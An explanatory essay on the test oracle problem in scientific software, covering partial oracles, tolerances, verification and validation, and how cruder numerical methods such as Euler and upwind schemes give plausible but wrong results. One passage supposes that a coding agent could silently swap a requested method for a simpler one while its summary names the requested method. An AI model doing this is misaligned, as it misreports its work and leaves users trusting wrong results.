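# The test oracle problem in scientific software, and why wrong output can look right

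## What does it mean to test a scientific program?

The test oracle problem is the difficulty of testing a program when nobody can tell right output from wrong, or when the only way to do so is impractical. It affects many kinds of software but is especially common in science, where people write programs to find out things they do not yet know. *Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018), a review of 62 studies, gives the examples of climate prediction and the simulation of nuclear weapons, which nobody can test in the field.

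In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe a test as a stimulus followed by an observation. The tester gives the program an input, observes what it does, and then has to judge the result. A test oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output for a given input is correct. The term goes back to the computer scientist William Howden, who used it in 1978.

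For a program that sorts numbers, the oracle is easy to find. If the input is 3, 1, 2, the output should be 1, 2, 3. For a longer list, the tester can check whether each number is at least as large as the one before it, and whether the output contains exactly the numbers that went in. The output is right if, and only if, it passes both checks. A computer can run them on a million lists overnight.

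Without the second check, the tester has only a partial oracle, a check that can show that some outputs are wrong but not that an output is right. It catches 2, 1, 3 but misses 1, 2, where the program has lost a number. The essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* gives an example from arithmetic. Few people know offhand what 1.465732 times 2.74312 is, yet anyone can reject an answer of 7,000,000. The true product is about 4.02, but hardly anyone would object to 4.12.

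A program that predicts how a pollutant spreads down a river takes the flow, the shape of the channel and the amount spilled as input, and outputs a curve of concentration over time at some point downstream. A tester can rule out a negative concentration, or more pollutant than was spilled, so partial oracles exist here too. But if the curve peaks at 10 milligrams per litre, the tester can't tell from the curve whether that is right, because a peak of 12 would have looked just as plausible. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker had programs like this in mind when she wrote about "nontestable" programs in 1980.

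One way to test a scientific program is to compare its output with that of a reference implementation, an existing program that people trust enough to use as a standard for new code. A team with a new river model could run it and an established one on the same river and compare the curves. The comparison is only as good as the reasons for trusting the reference implementation, and it will not reveal a mistake that both programs share.

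### From the river to the printed number

*One-Dimensional Transport with Inflow and Storage (OTIS)* (Runkel, 1998) documents a river program of this kind for the US Geological Survey (USGS), and how the program works shows where errors can get in.

The first step leads from the river to equations. OTIS rests on the assumption that concentration varies only along the stream, and not with depth or width. It treats the river as a main channel beside a "storage zone" of eddies, stagnant pockets and wet gravel that hold the dissolved substance back for a while. For a substance that does not react, the concentration C in the main channel then obeys

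∂C/∂t = −(Q/A) ∂C/∂x + (1/A) ∂/∂x (A D ∂C/∂x) + (q/A)(C_L − C) + α(C_S − C)

The left side is the rate at which concentration changes at one place. On the right, the first term describes how the flow Q carries the substance downstream through a channel of cross-section A. The second describes how the substance spreads out, at a rate set by the dispersion coefficient D. The third accounts for water entering from the sides at a rate q with concentration C_L, and the last for exchange with the storage zone, where the concentration is C_S. Errors at this step misdescribe the world, either by leaving out a process or by giving a coefficient the wrong value.

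The second step turns the equations into a numerical method. For most real rivers, nobody can solve such an equation by hand, so the modeller divides the river into segments and time into steps, and replaces the derivatives with differences between neighbouring values. In Runkel's first worked example, a creek in northern California, the segments are one metre long and the steps last three minutes. The solution of this approximate problem differs from that of the original equation, and the difference is called the discretisation error.

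Programs can do this chopping in different ways. OTIS uses the Crank–Nicolson method, which averages the rate of change at the beginning and end of each step. Runkel cites accuracy, efficiency and stability as the reasons. Wool, Ambrose and colleagues (2020), in *WASP 8*, describe a US Environmental Protection Agency water-quality program that solves a related equation by simpler means. It uses only the rate at the beginning of each step (Euler's method) and estimates downstream transport from the upstream neighbour alone. The agency has kept this scheme throughout the program's fifty-year history. The choice of method can affect the results a good deal. USGS also documents a river program whose calculation moves along with the water, which "dramatically reduces errors caused by numerical dispersion", a spreading of the pollutant that comes from the method and not from the river.

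The third step turns the method into code, and programmers can make mistakes here. Running the code also adds small errors. Computers keep a limited number of digits, which causes round-off error, and many programs solve their equations by repeatedly improving an approximate answer and stop before it has fully settled.

Hinsen's *The Approximation Tower in Computational Science* uses a simulation of the solar system to argue that numerical results generally come from a series of approximations, which is part of why scientific software is hard to test. Scientists cannot tell from a wrong number alone which step produced it. Kanewala and Bieman cite reports of scientists who thought they had to change the physics in their model, or invent a new algorithm, and later found small faults in the code.

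### Measuring the error

Suppose, for example, that the only process in the river problem is the breakdown of a pollutant at a rate of 10 per cent an hour, so that dC/dt = −0.1 C, and that the water starts with 100 milligrams per litre. This equation has an exact solution, which gives a concentration after ten hours of 100 × e⁻¹, or about 36.79 milligrams per litre.

Euler's method with one-hour steps applies the rate of loss at the start of each hour to the whole hour, which here means multiplying by 0.9 ten times. Crank–Nicolson averages the rates at the start and end of each hour, which here means multiplying by 0.95/1.05 ten times.

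| Method | Result, 1-hour steps | Discretisation error | Result, half-hour steps | Discretisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 34.87 | 1.92 | 35.85 | 0.94 |
| Crank–Nicolson | 36.76 | 0.031 | 36.78 | 0.008 |

A method has order of accuracy p if its discretisation error shrinks roughly in proportion to the p-th power of the time step or grid spacing. Euler's method has order 1 and Crank–Nicolson has order 2, so halving the step roughly halves Euler's error and divides the Crank–Nicolson error by about four.

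Real calculations are seldom this tidy, and the exact solution is usually unknown. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on simulating air flow, works through a case with three grids, each twice as fine as the last. The computed pressure recovery of an air inlet is 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050 on successive grids. The second change is smaller than the first by a factor of about 3.4, which corresponds to an order of convergence of 1.79, where theory predicts 2. Extrapolating to zero grid spacing gives 0.97130, so the estimated discretisation error on the finest grid is 0.0008. The tutorial attributes the lower order to factors such as uneven grids and shock waves.

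Engineers divide the checking of a simulation into verification and validation. *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (Roy, 2004) describes verification as solving the chosen equations correctly and validation as choosing the correct equations. Verification is a mathematical exercise, while validation needs measurements. Whether a model passes validation also depends on the purpose it is meant to serve. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), teaching material from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, warns that systems engineers use the two terms differently.

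Runkel's report contains an example of each. For verification, he ran OTIS on an invented stream in which a decaying substance enters at 100 units of concentration. The case is simple enough to have an exact solution, and the program's output closely matched that solution, with a peak of about 10 units two kilometres downstream. The match is good evidence that the parts of the program used in this case work, but the case doesn't test exchange with the storage zone, which Runkel had switched off.

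For validation, Runkel used the Californian creek, where researchers had injected chloride for three hours in 1972, raising its concentration at the top of the study stretch from 3.7 to 11.4 milligrams per litre. The simulated curves agreed well with the measurements 105 and 433 metres downstream. But he took the creek's coefficients from a study that had estimated them from the same experiment, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction for a new creek would be. Fitting can also hide numerical error. If a method spreads the pollutant too much, a smaller dispersion coefficient will compensate and make the curve match the measurements.

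ASME further divides verification into two tasks. Code verification compares the program's output with a known solution to check whether the program implements the equations correctly. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular result when no exact answer is available. A program can do well in code verification and still give a poor result if the grid is too coarse.

### Three ways to be wrong

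Go back to the decaying pollutant, and suppose a user has asked for a Crank–Nicolson calculation with one-hour steps. The program should print 36.76.

If a coding mistake makes the loop run nine times instead of ten, the program prints 40.63. The method and the equation are both fine, but the code does not implement them correctly.

The equation could also be wrong. Perhaps the pollutant evaporates as well, at 2 per cent an hour, and the real concentration after ten hours is 30.12. The program still prints 36.76, the correct solution to an equation that leaves out evaporation. Checking the code against the equation won't reveal this error, so somebody has to measure the concentration in the water.

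The program could instead use Euler's method and print 34.87. The equation is right, and the code contains no mistake in the usual sense, because it correctly multiplies by 0.9 ten times, as its author intended. With smaller steps, its answer approaches 36.79 at the rate theory predicts for Euler's method. The error is that the user asked for a different method, and a programmer could not find it by reading the code because the request isn't recorded there.

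How much this matters depends on the use. The Euler answer is about 5 per cent too low, whereas Crank–Nicolson would have been within a tenth of a per cent. An error of 5 per cent may be harmless in a rough estimate of a spill, but it matters more in a study of whether a river narrowly meets a legal limit. In either case, a report that names Crank–Nicolson as its method would be wrong about the method.

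*ASCEND* (2026), which describes AI agents for scientific computing, shows how cleanly a test can separate coding mistakes from errors of method. Its test problem is the flow of heat across a plate, which has one known solution for the original equation and another for the discretised version. The program's output agreed with the discretised solution to within round-off, so the code was solving the discretised equation correctly. The remaining difference from the original equation's solution was discretisation error, which shrank at second order, as it should. An Euler program for the decaying pollutant would also pass the first comparison if the tester calculated the expected value from the Euler method's formula.

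Method substitution means replacing the requested method with another, usually simpler one without saying so. Wool and colleagues state which scheme their program uses, so their choice does not count as substitution. Both people and machines can substitute methods. A person might do it when they cannot get a difficult solver to work and a deadline is close.

All three wrong programs above also contain a silent error, one that leaves a program running normally and its output plausible. Values such as 34.87 and 40.63 look reasonable to the user. If the programmer had instead dropped the minus sign from the decay equation, the result would have been about 272 milligrams per litre, more than the water held at the start, and the user would have noticed at once. A crash is even easier to notice, and Barr and colleagues class it among the "obvious" faults that can be recognised without special knowledge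 of the program.

Silent errors matter more when the person who wants the result did not write the program. Someone who codes a solver by hand at least knows which method it uses. A coding agent is a language model set up to write, run and revise code over many steps with little supervision, so its user may see only a plot and a short summary of the work.

Automatic checks can also miss errors. To test its checker, the *ASCEND* project planted ten realistic defects in its numerical code. One defect lowered the run from double precision (about sixteen significant digits) to single precision (about seven). The checker passed it because it had based its tolerance on the precision of the output rather than the precision the task required. Setting the required precision in advance allowed the checker to catch the defect.

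## Why is the right answer so often unknown?

Most writing on software testing assumes that testers can tell whether an output is correct. Weyuker called this the "oracle assumption" and argued in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) that it often fails. She defined a program as non-testable if it has no oracle or if using the oracle would take extraordinary effort.

She described three classes of such programs. One class is written to find an answer that people do not have. Barr and colleagues cite her point that people who already had the answer would not bother to write the program. A river model used to predict a spill belongs to this class.

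Other programs produce more output than anyone can check. With the one-metre segments and three-minute steps of Runkel's Californian example, simulating one day on a 500-metre stretch of river produces 240,000 concentrations. A tester could work out only a few of them by hand.

In the remaining class, the tester may misunderstand what the program should do. The storage zone in Runkel's model releases the pollutant slowly, which gives the concentration curve a long tail. A tester who has never heard of storage zones might expect a symmetrical curve and reject the correct one.

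Weyuker still saw some value in testing such programs. A tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one, as with the multiplication that could not come to 7,000,000, so a partial oracle can reveal faults.

### Oracles that miss errors and oracles that raise false alarms

Barr and colleagues define an oracle mathematically as a partial function from tests to the values true and false. "Partial" means that the oracle need not give a verdict on every test. They compare it with the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that decides every case and is always right. Nobody has access to the ground truth except in trivial cases, but it gives them a way to define two properties of real oracles:

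- An oracle is *sound* if every output it accepts is in fact correct.
- An oracle is *complete* if it accepts every output that is in fact correct.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of how language models can judge test results, gives the example of a program that reports whether a year is a leap year. A tester can check that any year reported as a leap year is divisible by 4. A correct program will never fail this check, so the check is complete. But it isn't sound, because a program that wrongly reports 1900 as a leap year will pass. It also doesn't test years that the program reports as ordinary. The checks for negative concentrations and for excess pollutant in the river are likewise complete but not sound.

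An oracle can also be sound but incomplete. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) describes one that expects exactly 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, even though users need no more accuracy than that. Staats and colleagues observe that testers usually try to make their oracles complete, but that oracles are rarely sound in practice, often because they check only part of the output. They note that the common assumption that a program is correct on the tests it has passed holds only if the oracle is sound.

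Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where their oracles come from. The largest group, with 317 publications, deals with *specified* oracles, which check a program against a formal description of what it should do, but few scientific programs have such a description.

Another 245 publications deal with *derived* oracles, which testers build from other evidence. This might be a second program written independently for the same task (a pseudo-oracle), a known relation between the outputs of several runs (a metamorphic relation), or an earlier version of the same program. Comparing a new version with an old one is called regression testing, and it is good at catching newly introduced errors but misses those that have been there from the start.

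*Implicit* oracles, the subject of 76 publications, check for obvious faults such as crashes and memory leaks. They work for almost any software but cannot detect silent errors. The remaining 56 publications cover cases where no automatic oracle is available and a person has to judge the output. Much of this work is about reducing that person's effort, for example by shortening the tests.

### What makes science different

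Kanewala and Bieman found five reasons why scientific programs lack oracles. Nineteen of the 62 studies in their review, about 30 per cent, reported at least one of them. The counts in the table overlap because some studies gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Studies | Software in one of the studies |
|---|---|---|
| The program seeks an unknown answer, so at best an approximate solution is available | 5 | Health-care simulations |
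| The calculation or its output is too complex for anyone to work out what to expect | 9 | Analysis of gene networks |
| The model is uncertain and has no single correct answer | 1 | Uncertainty estimates for three-dimensional measurements |
| The work is exploratory, so the requirements are unclear at the start | 4 | Solver libraries for large physics simulations |
| Floating-point arithmetic makes it hard to choose a tolerance | 4 | Models of the heart |

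These figures show which difficulties researchers had written about by January 2013, when Kanewala and Bieman did their search. The review selected papers that discuss testing, so the figures don't measure how many scientific programs have the problem.

Astronomy offers a clear example of a problem without an exact solution. A formula exactly describes the paths of two stars orbiting each other. No such general formula exists for three stars, so astronomers use a program to calculate the motion in small steps. They can check its results for two stars against the formula, but the answer for three comes from the program itself. Kanewala and Bieman warn that even where a formula exists, the person working out the expected value can make a mistake.

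**Chaotic output.** Some calculations greatly magnify tiny differences. One example starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). One programmer might write the formula that way and another as 4x − 4x², which is algebraically identical, but a computer rounds the two differently in about the sixteenth digit. The difference roughly doubles with each step on average, so after about sixty steps the two outputs bear no resemblance to each other, even though neither programmer has made a mistake. Weather models also magnify small differences, so a tester can compare two of them day by day only for a short period, and after that has to compare averages and other statistics.

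**Random output.** Many programs use random numbers. One simple program estimates π by scattering 10,000 random points over a square and counting how many land inside a circle. Its estimates vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.016. If the tester accepts anything within 0.033 of π, a correct program will fail about one run in twenty. Widening the tolerance to 0.05 reduces this to about one in 400, but a faulty program whose estimates average 3.12 will then usually pass. The Turing Way's *Challenges and exceptional cases in testing*, part of a handbook on reproducible research, suggests running such code many times and testing the distribution of the results. More runs give a more reliable average, but they take longer, and a correct program can still fail by chance.

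Measurements could in principle replace a formula as the source of the right answer, but the experiment may be too expensive, illegal or unsafe. One program in the review predicts how a product will perform, which would otherwise require large, expensive and possibly dangerous tests.

**The right answer may be known only for easy cases.** Scientists often test a program on a problem simple enough to solve by hand. For example, a river might have no chemical reactions and the same concentration of pollutant everywhere, including in the storage zone and in the water entering from the sides. Every term on the right-hand side of Runkel's equation is then zero, so the concentration should not change. A program whose dispersion coefficient is ten times too large will still get this right, because it multiplies the coefficient by zero. The test can reveal the error only if the concentration varies,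 but then the answer is harder to work out. Kanewala and Bieman add that simple data may fail to reveal round-off, truncation and overflow problems.

### How often developers run into the problem

*Testing Research Software* (Eisty, Kanewala and Carver, 2025) surveyed people who write research software about their testing and analysed 131 responses. Of the 129 people who answered a question about how often they had trouble determining expected outputs, 21 per cent said frequently, 37 per cent said often, 42 per cent said rarely and none said never.

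Among respondents from science projects, 63 per cent had trouble frequently or often, compared with 31 per cent of those from computer science projects. The computer science figure is rough because it is based on only 16 answers.

When Eisty and colleagues asked what the trouble was, the oracle problem was the largest category, with 39 of 111 answers. Complex problems or code accounted for 13 and non-determinism for 11. One respondent said that rough estimates, within 20 per cent either way, were possible but precise values usually were not.

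Fifty-six respondents said the difficulty also limited the number of tests they ran, while 70 said it did not. Of the 49 who described the effect, 23 ran the affected tests less often and 13 never ran them.

The sample probably isn't typical of scientists who program. Eisty and colleagues recruited through the mailing lists and chat channels of research software groups, and 82 per cent of respondents considered themselves research software engineers. The survey can't show whether scientists who write code only occasionally test less and notice the problem less, or find it harder.

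Choosing suitable tolerances was also difficult for 79 respondents, but not for 47. Only 28 answers described a solution. Seven of these amounted to adjusting the tolerance, and six were ad hoc.

### The tolerance problem

A correct program's output usually differs slightly from the exact answer, so a numerical test has to allow some error, and someone has to decide how much. *Examining random and designed tests to detect code mistakes in scientific software* (Kelly, Gray and Shao, 2011) calls this the "tolerance problem", a term from earlier work by Hook. Scientists often have expected values for only a few cases, and even those may be approximate, so they have to use wide tolerances.

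In the decaying pollutant example, the exact concentration after ten hours is 36.79 milligrams per litre, and the user has asked for Crank–Nicolson with one-hour steps. The table shows which programs pass at each of four tolerances.

| Tolerance | Accepted values | Crank–Nicolson, as requested (36.76) | Euler (34.87) | Crank–Nicolson, one step missing (40.63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29.43 to 44.15 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
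| 10% | 33.11 to 40.47 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 1% | 36.42 to 37.16 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 0.05% | 36.77 to 36.81 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

If the test's tolerance is 20 per cent, the accuracy of the survey respondent's rough estimates, it accepts both the cruder method and the coding mistake. Crank–Nicolson with these steps has a discretisation error of 0.08 per cent, so a tolerance of 0.05 per cent would reject a program that does exactly what the user asked.

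A tolerance of 1 per cent works well, but the tester needs to know the exact answer and the error to expect from each method to see that. It would also be too strict for a pollutant that decays faster. If the decay rate is 0.5 per hour instead of 0.1, the exact concentration after ten hours is 0.67 and the same Crank–Nicolson program prints 0.60. The program is still correct, but it fails the test because its error is now 10 per cent.

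The error also depends on the step size. Euler's method with one-minute steps gives 36.757, and so does Crank–Nicolson with one-hour steps. Both differ from the exact answer by about 0.03, so any practical tolerance that accepts one program will accept the other.

Kelly and colleagues measured the effect of loose tolerances by planting mistakes in small MATLAB functions and counting how many their tests detected. Their results confirmed Hook's finding that tests detect significantly fewer mistakes as the tolerance widens. They recommend looking for coding mistakes in individual modules before testing the whole program, because there is then less error from other sources to hide a mistake. In a study that Kanewala and Bieman review, climate modellers likewise found that testing an algorithm in small steps reduced the build-up of truncation and round-off error.

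More detailed figures come from software for graphics processors. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, studied tests of the small routines, called kernels, that do much of the arithmetic in language models. Many of them store numbers with only two or three significant digits to save time and memory, so round-off is a much bigger concern than in most scientific programs. The tests usually compare a kernel's output with that of a reference implementation and accept it if

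|output − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

where atol is a fixed allowance and rtol is a fraction of the reference value. PyTorch, a widely used library for this kind of work, supplies default values for both. For ordinary single-precision numbers, the defaults would allow the pollutant program an error of about 0.00006 milligrams per litre. The correct Crank–Nicolson result misses by more than 500 times that amount, because the defaults allow for round-off and not for discretisation error.

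Round-off alone can also make a test reject correct output. PyTorch's defaults rejected 24 per cent of the correct runs that Shi tested from one library, often because the reference was less accurate than the kernel. In one case the kernel returned the correct value, about 0.001465, but the test rejected it because the reference gave 0.001816, which is 24 per cent too high.

At the other extreme, the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, set both allowances to 0.5 in most cases of one test. With the same settings, the pollutant program could print anything from 17.9 to 55.7 and pass. The vLLM test missed a memory error that corrupted the output for some inputs. Besides its loose tolerance, the test had another weakness: it checked only a small part of the output. The developers later tightened the allowances to between 0.005 and 0.01.

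Careful tuning did not remove the conflict. Shi tried 400 ways of setting the tolerances for one library and planted 53 faults in its kernels. Settings that kept false alarms to 1 per cent or less on every group of inputs caught at most 31 of the faults. A method that calculates the permitted round-off separately for each input caught 50 and raised no false alarms. But it needs a reference program and a description of where the kernel rounds its numbers, and it does not estimate discretisation error. A scientist using it on the river model would still have to decide how much of that error to accept.

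Shi estimates that, over the histories of 11 kernel libraries, developers loosened test tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. Some of these changes were probably justified because the tests had been rejecting correct code. But loosening a tolerance can make a failing test pass whether or not the code is correct.

The strictest option is to allow no difference at all. *ASCEND* used a coding agent to speed up r.avaflow, a program that simulates landslides and similar flows, by dividing its work among several processor cores. Every new version had to reproduce the output of the single-core version bit for bit. One version ran about 27 per cent faster, and most scientists would have considered it correct, but the rule excluded it because it combined some multiplications and additions into single operations and therefore rounded differently.

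The rule also exposed an old mistake. Some differences looked like rounding noise, but the changes to the code could not account for them. The agent traced them to faults in the original program, one of which made the program read values it had never set. In a full-scale run, this fault erased parts of the flow's leading edge. After thirty simulated minutes, the flow's depth was wrong by as much as 33 metres in places. *ASCEND* reports that the program had run without crashing and that its output had looked plausible.

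## Why does a cruder method give a believable answer?

In the example of the decaying pollutant, Euler's method with one-hour steps gave 34.87 milligrams per litre where the exact answer was 36.79. But 34.87 is the exact answer to a slightly different problem, in which the pollutant breaks down at a rate of 10.54 per cent an hour instead of 10. At that rate, exactly nine tenths of it would remain after each hour, which is what Euler's method calculates. The output therefore starts at 100, falls smoothly and never goes below zero, as a decay curve should. To notice the error, a user would have to know the decay rate to within half a percentage point and check the curve against it.

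Crude methods give believable results mainly because they often solve a nearby problem almost exactly, and the nearby problem makes as much physical sense as the original. Numerical analysts call the study of such nearby problems backward error analysis. The textbook *Geometric Numerical Integration* (Hairer, Lubich and Wanner, 2006) uses it to interpret each step of a numerical method as almost the exact solution of a modified differential equation.

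Corless and Fillion (2016), in *Backward Error Analysis for Perturbation Methods*, use an approximate method to solve x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 and get 1.16, while the real root is about 1.167. Their value exactly solves x⁵ − x − 0.9403 = 0, so if the constant 1 in the original equation came from a measurement that could be 6 per cent out, 1.16 might be the true answer. Corless and Fillion see this as a good way to judge a solution, provided that somebody asks whether the modified problem is still a good model of the phenomenon, which a user can't do without knowing that the problem has changed.

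### Finding the nearby equation

In *The modified equation approach to the stability and accuracy analysis*, Warming and Hyett (1974) describe a general way to find the nearby equation, which they call the modified equation, for methods that work on a grid. They describe it as the equation the program actually solves, apart from round-off error.

The simplest case is a substance that flowing water carries along at a constant speed a:

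u_t + a u_x = 0

Here u is the concentration, and the subscripts stand for derivatives with respect to time t and position x. This is the river equation with only downstream transport kept. In the exact solution, the concentration profile moves downstream at speed a and keeps its shape.

The first-order upwind method estimates the slope u_x from a river segment, or cell, of length Δx and its upstream neighbour. With Euler steps of length Δt, the scheme is

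[u(x, t + Δt) − u(x, t)]/Δt + a[u(x, t) − u(x − Δx, t)]/Δx = 0

Dhaouadi, Duval and colleagues (2020), in *Stability theory for some scalar finite difference schemes*, set out the derivation for this scheme. It begins with the assumption that a smooth function u passes through all the values that the program computes. Taylor series then express the neighbouring values in terms of u and its derivatives at a single point:

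u(x, t + Δt) = u + Δt u_t + ½Δt² u_tt + …

u(x − Δx, t) = u − Δx u_x + ½Δx² u_xx − …

Putting these into the scheme gives

u_t + ½Δt u_tt + a u_x − ½aΔx u_xx + … = 0

The original equation is still there, along with two extra terms that shrink with the time step and the cell length. To combine them, one has to turn the second time derivative into a space derivative. To a first approximation u_t = −a u_x, and applying this twice gives u_tt = a² u_xx. The result is

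u_t + a u_x = D u_xx, where D = aΔx(1 − ν)/2 and ν = aΔt/Δx

The Courant number ν is the fraction of a cell that the water crosses in one time step. The term on the right describes diffusion and has the same form as the dispersion term in Runkel's equation when the channel is uniform. So the program spreads the pollutant out at a rate D, although the original equation has no diffusion term. Delarue and Lagoutière (2007), in *Probabilistic analysis of the upwind scheme for transport*, note that on a uniform grid the scheme approximates the original equation only to first order but the equation with diffusion to second order.

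### A pulse that arrives on time

Suppose the water moves at speed a = 1, the cells have length Δx = 0.01 and ν = 0.5. The extra diffusion is then D = 1 × 0.01 × 0.5/2 = 0.0025. The pollutant starts as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) pulse with a peak of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, or five cells, so its variance is 0.0025.

Diffusion at rate D adds 2Dt to the variance of a Gaussian pulse. At t = 1, after 200 steps, the variance has grown by 0.005, from 0.0025 to 0.0075. The amount of pollutant has not changed, so the wider pulse is lower, and its peak is √(0.0025/0.0075), or about 0.58.

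| Property of the pulse at t = 1 | Exact solution | Upwind method |
|---|---|---|
| Total amount | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Distance travelled by its centre | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Negative concentrations | None | None |
| Shape | Gaussian | Almost exactly Gaussian |
| Variance | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| Peak concentration | 1.00 | 0.58 |

A tester who checked the total, the arrival time and the sign of the concentrations would find nothing wrong, because the nearby equation satisfies these sensible partial oracles just as well as the original does.

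Delarue and Lagoutière offer another way to understand the spreading by interpreting the upwind scheme as a random walk that follows the true path on average. With ν = 0.5, each new value is the average of a cell's old value and that of its upstream neighbour. It is as if each particle of pollutant had an even chance at each step of staying where it was or moving one cell downstream. After 200 steps, a particle has moved 100 cells on average, exactly the right distance. But some particles have moved further than others, and the variance of their positions is 200 × ¼ = 50 squared cells, or 0.005.

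The coin-tossing calculation is useful because it gives the same variance for the pulse as the modified equation without relying on that equation, which has its critics. The full modified equation has infinitely many terms, and *A critical analysis of the modified equation technique of Warming and Hyett* (1990) argues that the concept is not mathematically well defined. Cutting the series short can also mislead. Dhaouadi and colleagues show that for one common heat-flow scheme, the shortened equation wrongly predicts stability for every step size. For the pulse, the program computes a peak of 0.5770, while the equation with diffusion gives 0.5774 and the equation the user chose gives 1. The error in the peak is therefore about a thousand times smaller when measured against the equation with diffusion than against the one the user chose.

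A user who knew that the water did not spread the pollutant would still notice the error, because the pulse should have kept its height. But pollutants do spread in a real river, and a peak of 0.58 is what one would expect if the true diffusivity were 0.0025. A sharp edge would not reveal the error either. *Richardson Extrapolation for Linearly Degenerate Discontinuities* (2012) gives the corresponding result for a sudden jump in concentration, which becomes a smooth S-shaped curve. With the numbers above, the curve would take about 18 cells to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of the jump, much as a front does in a river with real mixing.

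A user who shortens the time step to be safe makes the result worse. Halving the step, which lowers ν to 0.25, raises D to 0.00375 and lowers the peak to 0.5.

The resemblance to a real process causes trouble in several fields. In clouds, the range of droplet sizes does widen over time, through turbulent mixing, differences in particle composition and other causes. Olesik, Banaśkiewicz and colleagues (2020) studied how much widening comes from the calculation instead, in *On numerical broadening of particle-size spectra*. In a test with a known solution, the upwind method visibly widened the size distribution and lowered its peak. Correcting the method for its own diffusion reduced the false widening by up to a factor of ten on the same grid, but required more computation.

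Simulations of the gas discs in which planets form have a similar problem with viscosity. *Measuring the Numerical Viscosity in Simulations of Protoplanetary Disks in Cartesian Grids* (2023) measured the viscosity that the grid adds. The solver was more accurate than the upwind method but still added false viscosity, which appeared to shrink with the square of the grid spacing.

In simulations of polymer solutions, numerical diffusion can produce effects that look physical. *Linear instability in planar viscoelastic Taylor-Couette flow* (2025) found that it led to phenomena like those that appear when the equations explicitly include polymer diffusion. The paper also notes that numerical diffusion varies in space and time, so a single constant diffusion coefficient D describes it only roughly.

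### Fitting hides the error

So far we have assumed that the user knows the true equation. Often, though, the user has to fit some of its coefficients to measurements, and the fitting can remove the last sign that anything is wrong.

Suppose the river has a true diffusivity of 0.004. At t = 1 the observed pulse has a variance of 0.0025 + 2 × 0.004 = 0.0105. A user with the upwind program tries different diffusivities until the simulated pulse matches the observed one. Because the program adds a numerical diffusivity of 0.0025, the user gets a match by entering 0.0015. The height, width and arrival time of the pulse agree with the data, but the fitted diffusivity is too small by a factor of about 2.7.

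The mistake becomes visible when conditions change. If the water flows twice as fast and the user keeps the same cells and the same ν, the program's own diffusion doubles to 0.005. Together with the fitted 0.0015, this gives a variance of 0.0155 at t = 1. If the river's true diffusivity has stayed the same, the variance should still be 0.0105 and the peak should be 0.49, but the program gives a peak of 0.40.

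Fitting can compensate for only so much error. If the true diffusivity were 0.001, the user would need a fitted value of −0.0015, which makes no physical sense. Even with the diffusivity set to zero, the simulated pulse would be too wide, so the user would have reason to suspect the program.

Without such a warning, a good fit can discourage further checks. *Discretization-optimized Bayesian model calibration for nonlinear constitutive modeling in heat conduction* (2026) recommends refining the numerical model if its misfit to the data is significantly larger than the measurement error, and stopping once the two are close. This rule saves computing time. But it would accept the upwind program with a diffusivity of 0.0015, because fitting has already removed the misfit.

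The first wave of COVID-19 in Germany provides an example with real data. In 2020, Dehning and colleagues published a model that divides the population into susceptible, infected and recovered people and advances in one-day steps, which amounts to Euler's method. Creswell, Shepherd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the impact of numerical solvers on inference for differential equation models*, fitted this model to seven weeks of daily case counts, once with one-day steps and once with steps of a tenth of a day. The two fitted curves overlap almost completely. But for the early part of the epidemic, the one-day version gave a value about 10 per cent higher for the basic reproduction number, which is the average number of people one infected person infects when nearly everyone is susceptible.

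The difference arises because Euler's method underestimates exponential growth. If infections grow at a rate of 0.25 a day, the exact solution multiplies them by e^0.25, or 1.284, each day, but a one-day Euler step multiplies them by only 1.25. To match data that grow by a factor of 1.284 a day, the Euler model needs a rate of 0.284 a day.

Nobody knows the true reproduction number, so the 10 per cent is a difference between two calculations, not a measured error. One could also treat the one-day version as a model in its own right, but its growth parameters would then mean something different from those of the differential equations, and a reader who compared them with another study's might draw the wrong conclusion.

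Hydrologists have found much larger discrepancies. Kavetski and Clark (2010), in *Ancient numerical daemons of conceptual hydrological modeling*, tested eight numerical schemes on six models that calculate streamflow from rainfall, with data from 13 river basins. In one model of a New Zealand basin, the coefficient for the maximum amount of water the upper soil layer can hold was about 50 millimetres when fitted with Euler's method and about 500 millimetres when fitted with an almost exact solution of the same equations.

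The fitted streamflows were still nearly identical whichever scheme was used, and the best fit scores were comparable. The simulated soil water differed considerably, but a hydrologist who compares only streamflow with measurements would not see that. Kavetski and Clark write of an "illusion of adequacy" and suggest that errors from the numerical method may be cancelling errors in the model itself.

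They then ran the fitted models on 19 other years of data from two American rivers. On the French Broad River in North Carolina, Euler's method lost more accuracy on average than a more stable scheme of the same order. In one storm it added an error of 5 millimetres a day, compared with 0.1 for the stable scheme. On the much drier Guadalupe the differences were smaller, and Euler's method sometimes did better by luck. New data can therefore expose an error that fitting has hidden, but don't always.

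### Averages and plots

A crude method can also look good because the user examines a number that the error barely affects. In the pulse example, the computed total amount of pollutant passing a point downstream and its average arrival time are both exactly right. But if the legal limit is a peak concentration of 0.8, the computed pulse stays within it even though the true pulse exceeds it.

In a 1988 study of cloud droplets, recounted by Olesik and colleagues, Tsang and Rao compared the upwind method with MPDATA, a scheme that corrects for much of upwind's diffusion. MPDATA was better at keeping the range of droplet sizes narrow but worse at predicting the average radius, so anyone who judged the methods by the average alone would have preferred upwind, the cruder one. The width of the range also matters because it affects how often droplets collide and how a cloud interacts with radiation.

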